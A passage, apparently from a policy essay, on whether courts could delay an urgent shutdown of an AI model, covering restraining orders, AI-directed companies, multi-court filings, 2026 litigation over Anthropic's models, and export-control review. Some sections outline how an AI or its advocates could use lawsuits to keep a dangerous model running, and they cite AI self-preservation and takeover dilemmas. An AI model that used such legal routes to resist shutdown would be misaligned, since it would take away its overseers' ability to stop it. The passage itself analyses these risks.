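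Judge Evelio Grillo granted the TRO that day anyway. He gave the two sides until Monday to appoint an independent doctor, according to CNN's *Judge extends temporary restraining order to keep brain-dead 13-year-old on life support* (2013). The doctor confirmed the diagnosis, and on 24 December Grillo ruled that Jahi was legally dead. But he told the hospital to "maintain the status quo" until 30 December, according to Children's Hospital Oakland's *Jahi McMath statements* (2013). Shortly before that order expired, he extended it to 7 January to give the family time to petition an appeals court, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Life support extended for girl declared brain dead*.

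On 5 January, before that time ran out, the hospital released Jahi to the coroner under an agreement with the family, and the coroner handed her over to her mother. She remained on a ventilator, mostly in New Jersey, until June 2018. The 16-day delay had let the family take her out of the hospital's control, and the hospital never carried out its decision.

Jahi's case is the best evidence that a judge can act before resolving a question of legal status. Grillo issued the order within hours, over the hospital's objection, and kept it in force for two weeks after deciding the question against the family. But Jahi's mother was a parent suing over her own child, and no court doubted that Jahi had been a person until at least 12 December. An advocate for an AI has neither advantage. Keeping Jahi on the ventilator also endangered no one, and the hospital mainly objected that its staff had to care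 for a body. Finally, Jahi's mother could move her elsewhere, but an advocate couldn't move a model because the developer owns the weights.

### The order over a ChatGPT account

A court has also acted quickly against an AI developer. The woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT filed her case on a Thursday, and Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco granted the TRO at an emergency hearing the following Monday. Bloomberg Law reported that he also told OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by that Friday. Her lawyer said the judge had needed "less than one business day", although the order came four calendar days after the lawsuit.

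OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before she sued, so Kahn was ordering the company to keep it suspended. He did so after hearing that the man had threatened the woman's life and was about to leave custody. If the case is a guide to how judges treat danger, it suggests that they will act fast to keep an AI service switched off.

The case also supports the worried view because it suggests that a judge in a hurry may affect the interests of people who are not at the hearing. In *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, the law professor Volokh objected that the man whose access was at stake would have no say at the hearing. He also thought that a court order cutting off the man's access raised a free-speech problem that the woman's lawyers had not discussed. In the noon example, the absent people would be the owners of the networks that the model might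 break into next.

### Plaintiffs that are already legal persons

A customer that buys access to a model can sue without claiming anything about what AI is. Suppose a hospital has a contract that requires the developer to give 90 days' notice before retiring a model. If the developer stops the model at noon without notice, the hospital can claim a breach that afternoon and ask a judge to order the service restored. It would have to show that money could not repair the loss, which it might do with a sworn statement that doctors rely on the model to watch for sepsis. The developer would probably point to a clause that lets it suspend service for security reasons, and the judge would have to read the contract before deciding whether the hospital was likely to win.

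Even a narrow order of this kind could be dangerous. A judge might tell the developer to restore access for only one hospital, but the developer would have to run the model to do so. How dangerous that would be depends on whether the problem lies in the model itself or in what particular users did with it.

Some legal scholars think an AI could go to court by running a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the 2010s that American law on limited liability companies already permits this. A founder would set up a company, sign an operating agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. The company would be a legal person that could own property, sign contracts and sue, even though the program itself had no legal status. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern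 thought a careful founder could write the agreement to avoid such rules, or have two companies own each other.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible and regarded them as a serious threat. LoPucki expected criminals to find them useful and doubted that states would ban them, because states compete for company registration fees. Other scholars reject Bayern's reading, arguing that legislatures never meant these laws to allow companies without people.

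The dispute matters less for an emergency than it first appears to, because an AI could direct a company that has a cooperative human member, which nobody doubts is legal. The company would still need an injury and a legal claim of its own, most obviously under a customer's contract with the developer that runs the model. It would then face the same objections as the hospital, and the judge would have less sympathy for it. In federal court it would also need a human lawyer, because companies can't represent themselves there. The advantage of a company is that it persists, so an AI directing one could prepare the contract, the evidence and the court papers months before any shutdown, and have a lawyer ready to file them within minutes.

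### Filing in several courts

People who want to stop a shutdown could improve their chances by going to more than one court. If ten judges each had a 5% chance of granting a TRO, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would grant it would be about 40%. One order is enough, because a judge with authority over the developer can order it to act wherever its servers are. The developer would have to obey that order until a higher court intervened, even if the other nine judges had refused to grant one.

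In December 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project filed three nearly identical habeas petitions for chimpanzees in different New York counties, including one for Hercules and Leo, and lost all three. It then asked for the same relief for Hercules and Leo in Manhattan, where Jaffe agreed to hear what became the Stanley case. The university objected that another judge had already refused. Jaffe answered that the earlier judge had refused without a hearing, which did not count as a decision on the merits, and that a failed habeas petition does not bar another. New York also requires judges who refuse a valid writ to pay the detained person $1,000.

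Her ruling also shows how little the extra filing achieved. New York trial judges must follow an appeals court from another part of the state until their own appeals court or the state's highest court rules otherwise. A fourth judge could give the group the hearing it wanted, but still had to apply the same law. The group also could not choose its judge, because the court assigned one at random. Once a judge has considered and decided a petition, others of equal rank in the state may refuse to hear it, and they disfavor repeat petitions that offer nothing new.

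These limits make the 40% figure too high. Judges would not decide independently, because a lawyer who asks for an order in the other side's absence has a professional duty to disclose facts that hurt the client's case, including any earlier refusals. Federal judges also tend to leave a dispute to the court that received it first. The limits are weaker when the plaintiffs are different customers with separate contracts, because each has its own claim and no need to coordinate with the others. An advocate for the model could also avoid Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, which have laws against AI personhood, but would need a court elsewhere with authority over the developer.

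### Bengio's and Harari's warnings

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that giving rights to AI systems would be a huge mistake. He said that leading models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that if they had rights, people would not be allowed to shut them down. He compared giving them rights to granting citizenship to an alien species that had turned out to be hostile.

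The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more concerned with companies. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes his warning that legal personhood could produce "corporations without humans" that grow very successful, "lobbying politicians, suing you in court". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* that June, while conceding that letting AIs act on their own judgment carried real risks. Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, expects AI systems with legal personhood to challenge even modest safeguards, such as labelling rules for AI-generated content.

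Bengio's warning depends on AI systems getting a strong right, something like a right to life. Harari's depends only on what Brakel calls the "thin" form of personhood, which companies already have and which lets them sue. Thin personhood would remove only one obstacle to a TRO, because a plaintiff that can sue still needs a claim. Neither change looks close in the United States, where 77% of registered voters in a June 2026 poll wanted the law always to treat AI as a tool under human control. But the McMath order shows that an advocate may not need either change, since Grillo kept the ventilator on while he considered the question and for two weeks after he had decided it.

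### Public danger and standing

These examples are weak because obeying the order put nobody at risk. An elephant stayed in her zoo, a girl stayed in her hospital bed, and an account stayed locked. Judges considering an emergency order must also weigh the harm it would do to the defendant and the public, and a developer in the noon example could describe that harm in detail. In 2008 the US Supreme Court lifted two restrictions that lower courts had placed on the Navy's use of sonar in training. It held that the Navy's need to train outweighed the harm to whales and the people who study them, even if that harm was irreparable. A judge who followed that reasoning would be unlikely to keep a model running after it had attacked a customer, whatever the judge thought about machine consciousness.

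This reply assumes that the judge hears from the developer. If the petition arrives after hours and nobody at the company answers the phone, the judge may know only what the petitioner has sworn to. The developer could ask the judge to dissolve a mistaken order on short notice, so it would probably last only hours or a couple of days. That could still be serious if the model were spreading through other people's systems. A developer could reduce the risk by having a lawyer on call and a sworn statement from an engineer ready to file.

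Many petitions would fail sooner than that, as Seth Brunell's did in Vermont, partly for lack of standing. In Los Angeles, a man who had given $50 to the city's zoo asked for a TRO to stop the zoo from sending two elephants, Billy and Tina, to Tulsa. He said that the zoo had led donors to expect something like a sanctuary. The judge refused and said that the City Council was a better place for the dispute, according to MyNewsLA. An AI's advocate in federal court in California would also face the precedent of *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a suit in the name of the world's whales and dolphins. The appeals court held that animals could not sue under the environmental laws at issue because Congress had not authorized them to, and Congress has not authorized AI systems to sue either.

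### Suspension without deletion

A judge who takes an advocate's claim seriously can protect the model without keeping it running, by forbidding the developer to delete the weights but allowing it to stop every copy. This meets the advocate's best argument, because the developer could restart the model from the same weights if the advocate won. Stopping every copy also removes most of the danger. Judges already order parties to keep data they would otherwise delete, usually as evidence.

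McMenamin did not choose this compromise in 2003, but the organizers of that hearing had equated switching BINA48 off with death. Dutton came closer to it two years later with his temporary shut-off. The distinction between switching a system off and destroying it is much clearer for a current AI model. An advocate could argue that leaving a conscious model idle for months wrongs it, but that is a much smaller loss than destroying its weights.

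The developer may be able to avoid even this order by promising to keep the weights. The Nonhuman Rights Project says it asked for the TRO over Happy only after the Bronx Zoo went back on an assurance that it did not intend to move her. Anthropic has already promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. If a company lawyer repeated that promise in court, the advocate could show little irreparable harm. The promise also covers models in significant use inside the company, but it may not cover a model that misbehaved in testing before any such use. An order would matter more for that kind of model.

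In rare cases the deletion itself might be urgent, for example if intruders were inside the developer's network and copying files. The judge could then let the developer erase the copies on its servers as long as it kept one encrypted copy offline.

The compromise of storing the model's weights does not help customers, because a hospital whose software has stopped working needs a running model. Customers' suits are therefore the most likely to prolong a real danger, and they can be brought under existing law. A judge who wanted to help the hospital might order the developer to supply a different model, or to run the old one for a few days while disconnected from other networks.

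## The view that courts should be able to delay a shutdown

People who want courts to be able to delay a shutdown worry that whoever orders it may be mistaken about the danger or may be using safety as a pretext to punish someone. Some also think that an AI system may have interests that deserve a hearing. There is much better evidence for the worry about mistaken or vindictive orders. In 2026 the US government restricted an AI developer on security grounds that a federal judge found baseless.

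### Anthropic v. Department of War

At the start of 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. Anthropic's terms forbade using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, but Anthropic refused.

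On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government had never before applied the label to an American company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

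Hegseth's formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under the newer one, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sued | 9 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Emergency relief | Granted 26 March, but held back for seven days | Refused 8 April |
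| Final ruling | 27 August: the measures were illegal | 25 September: the label was lawful, by 2–1 |
| Afterwards | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order. Judge Rita Lin treated this as a request for a preliminary injunction so that the government had time to respond. She granted the injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but delayed its effect for a week so that the government could ask the appeals court for a stay. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency stay.

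Lin's final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that a hearing could have exposed a basic mistake. The government based the label entirely on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a model running on the department's systems. The department also tests each new version before using it.

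The D.C. Circuit, however, accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to the company's financial losses, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It added that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

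That case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The litigation is good evidence that a government can restrict an AI company for bad reasons and that a judge can find this out, but weaker evidence that courts can act quickly. Anthropic is a legal person with excellent lawyers and a strong claim, yet it waited 17 days for an order and up to another week for the order to take effect. A government could delete a model's weights in far less time. The victory was also incomplete because the label under the newer statute stayed in force throughout, and a government that can rely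 on two statutes can keep a restriction in place even if a court blocks its use of one.

We can learn even less from the case about a runaway system. The measures restricted Anthropic's business, and nobody alleged that Claude had attacked anyone. Lin's injunction also left the Department of War free to stop using Claude, so it never forced anyone to keep a model running. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that national security should not end judicial review but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for a reliable supplier.

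### When the government must hold a hearing first

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to object beforehand. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much a hearing would reduce it, and the burden on the government. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Lin's example was freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group could move it.

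Lin and the D.C. Circuit both accepted this exception but disagreed about whether the government had needed to hurry. Lin saw no sign of urgency. Hegseth's department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the announcement, and one of its officials told the company on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly justified giving notice after the exclusion.

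The exception to the right to a prior hearing is old and covers even irreversible acts. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without a hearing first, because the owner could sue for damages later. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing when a drug test on his horse came back positive. But it also held that the state had violated his rights by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards.

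A government that shut down a model that was breaking into networks would almost certainly qualify for the exception. It would have more trouble justifying deleting the model immediately, because deletion can usually wait. The constitutional duty binds only governments, so it doesn't apply to a private developer that shuts down its own model. Requiring developers to justify a shutdown in advance would take a contract or a new law.

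### The argument from uncertain moral status

The case for giving the AI itself a hearing starts from the possibility that it is conscious. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023) that people should give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, and they expected some AI systems to meet that threshold by 2030.

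The argument that an AI's moral weight entitles it to a court hearing also needs the premise that someone should speak for a being before anyone destroys it. This premise is most plausible for deletion, which is permanent. Forrest, the former federal judge who would give a possibly sentient AI the benefit of the doubt, would presumably accept it.

The argument is much weaker for suspension, because nothing is running that could suffer. The nearest human comparison is probably general anesthesia. If each running copy is a being that matters in its own right, stopping a thousand copies would end a thousand lives, but then the end of any ordinary conversation would also be a death, and no court could hold a hearing for each one. A developer can also save the text a copy was working on and load it into the same model later, which would restore most of what made that copy distinctive.

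The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has pointed out the opposite risk, that people who give full rights to systems with no inner life may sacrifice real human interests for nothing. In an urgent shutdown, those interests belong to the people the model endangers. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is conscious may justify storing a copy of its weights, but it can't justify leaving the model free to act in a hospital's network.

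Even if we were certain the model was a person, it would not have a right to keep running. Police in the United States can arrest a dangerous suspect without a hearing, but a judge must review a warrantless arrest, generally within 48 hours. If an AI had the same rights as a human suspect, the developer could still stop it immediately and defend the decision in court two days later. At most, the moral-status argument supports a right to a hearing before being deleted.

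### Salib and Goldstein's argument from safety

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems some legal rights would protect people, whether or not the systems can suffer. They consider future systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals conflict with human ones. People could switch off such a system, and it could try to disempower them first. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace to a fight.

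To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Now suppose that AI systems can own property, make contracts and sue for damage, and that the resulting trade raises the value of peace to 6. Attacking a peaceful partner would then yield 4 instead of 6. Peace becomes stable, although each side still has to trust the other not to strike first.

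Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right against needless harm, like the protection many animals have, would do little for human safety. In the example, an attack would still be worth more than peace (4 versus 3). They therefore propose giving AI systems the economic rights that companies already have.

These rights do not include a right not to be switched off, but they would be hard to enjoy without some protection from deletion. An AI that its developer could erase at any moment would have little reason to save money or honor a long contract. A consistent version of the proposal would probably protect a law-abiding system from arbitrary deletion, but not necessarily one that had attacked somebody, since the aim is to give AIs a reason not to attack.

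The proposal would still make lawsuits over shutdowns more likely. If an AI could make contracts and sue, courts would no longer dismiss its case at the outset for lack of personhood. It could claim that a shutdown breached its own contract and ask for a restraining order that evening. The argument also depends on the AI continuing to need people as trading partners. If it could do everything more cheaply itself, trade would be worth less to it, and attacking might again be in its interest. The dilemma hardly arises for a model that its developer can stop before it is able to resist.

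### Reviewing a shutdown afterwards

The obvious alternative to delay is to suspend the model at once, keep its weights and let a judge review the decision afterwards. If the shutdown was wrong, users would have lost service for a while, and the AI, if it has interests, would have lost some time. A court can also order a proper hearing without lifting the restriction in the meantime. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had not followed fair procedures when it labeled Hesai, a maker of sensors for cars, a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to be redone but left the label in place, as Lin noted in her August order.

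People who favor delay answer that restarting the model can't reverse some losses. Within weeks of the February announcements, three Anthropic deals together worth more than $180 million had collapsed, and both courts accepted that the company could not recover such losses from the government. A hospital that relied on a suspended model could lose patients. Security can suffer too. Former military leaders told Lin that the measures against Anthropic would harm readiness and operational safety. Although the Department of War had called Claude a significant risk, it allowed up to 180 days to remove the model from its systems.

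These are good reasons to withdraw a model gradually when the danger is speculative. They are much weaker when the model is already causing harm, because every hour of delay then hurts people too. For the same reasons, review after a shutdown must be fast to be worth much. The D.C. Circuit heard argument in Anthropic's case within six weeks of agreeing to expedite it, but didn't rule until 200 days after the company sued. A law that allowed immediate suspension could require a hearing within two or three days and forbid deletion of the model until the judge had ruled. That would protect against a vindictive order almost as well as a power to delay would, without keeping a dangerous model running.

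### Shutdown mechanisms as a hazard

Some critics object to the off switch itself. In August 2025 David Reber, the chief security officer of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against proposals to build remote kill switches into AI chips because he thought hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use them. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. But Reber's point is sound for any switch that works remotely on other people's machines. It applies much less to a developer's ability to stop copies of an AI system on servers the developer already controls.

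In 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a different objection to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. She expected programmers to hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

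The Department of War's memo about Anthropic also concerned the danger of an off switch. The department's main fear was that the company would make Claude stop working during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". This answer helped Anthropic in California, but it also means the company could not stop the government's copies of Claude if they became dangerous. A court order telling Anthropic to leave those copies running would have no effect either, since only the government and its contractors can switch them off.

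The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make this problem worse. If a supplier's power to interrupt a model counts as a security risk even when the supplier has good motives, a developer that builds a reliable remote shutdown may lose government customers. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the statute to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Her reading would leave room for a shutdown mechanism that the developer had disclosed.

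Requiring a judge's approval before anyone used a shutdown switch would make abuse harder, but it would also delay the shutdown in every real emergency. A developer could get much of the same protection by requiring two authorized people to approve a shutdown and recording their reasons for a judge to review later.

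## Whether emergency powers keep courts out

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest and most powerful models within hours. The government lifted the order 18 days later, and a customer that had sued over it dropped the case. This is the closest real example of a government-forced emergency shutdown. The order took full effect before any judge saw it, but the episode doesn't show whether a judge could have stopped it. That depends largely on which statute the government uses. Judges have blocked some emergency orders within days, but some statutes leave them almost nothing to review.

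### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took their findings to the Treasury Secretary. A day of hurried exchanges followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

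It was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license to export something and takes effect immediately. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign staff in California. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Breaking export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison (Business Law Today, 2026), so Anthropic had good reason to comply before disputing the letter.

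The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, DW reported.

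### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts this account with Anthropic's claim that a tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about.

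On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested could write the same code, including a much weaker Anthropic model and one from a Chinese company. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

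Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this version of events, though its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The government has been vaguer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of Commerce, handles such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that center have since agreed that the company's old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong.

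Kessler also explained that the department could move so fast because an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary applications for export licenses (S&P Global, 2026). One department can therefore restrict a model in an afternoon. That speed is useful if the model is attacking a power grid, but acting alone leaves out the other departments' reviewers, who are the people most likely to notice a mistake.

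### Whether using a model is an export

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. The first is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a license if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

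The government's bigger difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send prompts to servers that hold the weights and get answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

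The department can treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law counts that as an export to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is different because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. It compares this to sharing compiled software, which the rule on domestic disclosures doesn't cover, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

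The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that a foreign company could copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build something on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. But the second argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, not every answer to every foreigner, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them, which is disputed.

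Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis. But it would have been nearly useless for the purpose, because ordinary users never receive the weights. It would mainly have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

The challengers probably had the better argument under an ordinary reading of the rules, but it didn't keep the models running for even a day, because a company that receives such a letter risks prosecution if it waits for a court to decide whether the letter is lawful.

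### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. Its product ran on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it would ask for an injunction while the case went on, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

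Legion argued that no statute authorized the order. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Perhaps its most ambitious argument relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before claiming power over something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the Trump administration's emergency tariffs in February, a decision that Rasser says rested on this doctrine.

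No court is reported to have ruled on any of this. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access was restored. One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI systems "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

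Legion's suit therefore delayed nothing, but it might have if the restrictions had lasted longer. An injunction against the Commerce Department would have allowed Anthropic to offer the models to foreigners again, though it would not have required it to. Anthropic wanted to do so and would probably have restored access the same day. If a developer agrees with the government that its model is dangerous, a customer who gets the government's order blocked would still have to sue the developer to regain access. Blocking the order is dangerous when the government is right about the model but the developer disagrees and restores access.

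### How much of the order a court could have reviewed

Courts normally review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets a judge set aside a decision that is unlawful, unreasonable or poorly explained. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts almost everything the Commerce Department does under the export control statute from the act's provisions on judicial review and from its requirement to consult the public before making rules.

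A company can still claim that the department acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). The leading case on export controls involved Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. In July 2020 the department accused it of using forced labor and put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Changji sued the following year, arguing that the statute allowed listing for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. A trial judge refused an injunction in November 2021, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in July 2022.

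Judge Gregory Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, explained that a challenger must show that Congress ruled out ordinary review only by implication, that there is no other way to get the claim heard, and that the agency plainly broke a specific, clear and mandatory ban in the statute. An agency's misreading of the law is not enough. Judges must also give extra deference to the government on foreign policy and national security. Katsas repeated an earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Changji lost because the statute did not clearly forbid what the Commerce Department had done, and a catch-all clause allowed other actions "necessary to carry out" the statute's purposes.

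Legion would have fared badly under this test. Its best point was that remote use of a model isn't an export, and the likely response is that the statute doesn't clearly say so. In 2025, the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of *ultra vires* claims in a case about licensing nuclear waste storage. Some export measures are more vulnerable to challenge. A Lawfare article argues that the administration's 25% charge on exports of advanced chips to China is illegal because the same statute expressly prohibits it. A challenger who can point to an express ban has a real chance, but no statute expressly bans controls on access to an AI model.

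Constitutional claims also survive, because section 4821 mentions only the Administrative Procedure Act and courts expect Congress to be explicit when it bars such claims. A company in Anthropic's position could argue that an order was punishment for its speech. Anthropic had some evidence of hostility, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. A similar claim later helped Anthropic win its separate case against the Department of War in California.

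Another argument against a shutdown is that the software itself is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export license before publishing his encryption program, and a federal court in California agreed that his source code was protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this reasoning probably covers the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine rather than to people. They think the First Amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model. If so, the strongest free-speech claim against a shutdown may belong to the model's users, as it did when the Chinese app WeChat faced a ban.

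### The TikTok and WeChat orders

On 6 August 2020 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. IEEPA lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The orders gave the Commerce Department 45 days to decide which transactions to ban. The department published its decision on Friday 18 September and planned to start enforcing the ban on WeChat that Sunday. A group of American WeChat users had already sued, and on Saturday Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the ban.

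Beeler found that the users had raised serious questions about free speech, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat. She accepted that China posed a security threat in general but saw little evidence that banning the app for everyone would address it. Eight days later, TikTok won an order from Judge Carl Nichols in Washington that stopped the government from removing it from American app stores, a few hours before the ban was to begin. In October a judge in Pennsylvania blocked the remaining restrictions on TikTok at the request of three people who made TikTok videos. President Biden revoked both executive orders behind the bans in June 2021.

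The TikTok rulings rested on the Berman Amendment, an exception that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988. It forbids the president to use IEEPA to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, such as books, films and news reports. Nichols reasoned that videos and messages are informational materials and that banning the app would indirectly stop people from exchanging them.

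Legion raised the same exception against the June 2026 order. A model's answers are mostly text, so the comparison is plausible, at least for a customer who wants help with a contract, but it is much less convincing for an agent that breaks into computers, which does far more than pass on information. Another weakness is that the exception limits IEEPA, while Lutnick had relied on the export control statute. That statute's regulations have a narrower exemption for software that is already widely available, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes as a plausible defense for Anthropic.

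These cases are the best American evidence that judges will block an emergency order against a technology company before it takes effect. They differ from an urgent AI shutdown in two ways. The plaintiffs had about six weeks' warning, while Anthropic had none. And the government feared what China might later do with the apps' data and influence, so a short delay did it little harm.

TikTok's later history also suggests that a clear statute matters more than an emergency declaration. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, even though it accepted for the sake of argument that free speech was at stake.

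### Acting first and holding the hearing later

Due process generally lets the government act before holding a hearing in an emergency, as in the 1908 case about rotten food in Chicago. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a more useful precedent for AI because it concerned a statute that works much like a kill switch. Under that federal strip-mining law, an inspector who finds an immediate danger to the public, or a significant and imminent environmental harm, must order the mine to stop work at once. The operator can then ask for temporary relief, and the government must answer within five days.

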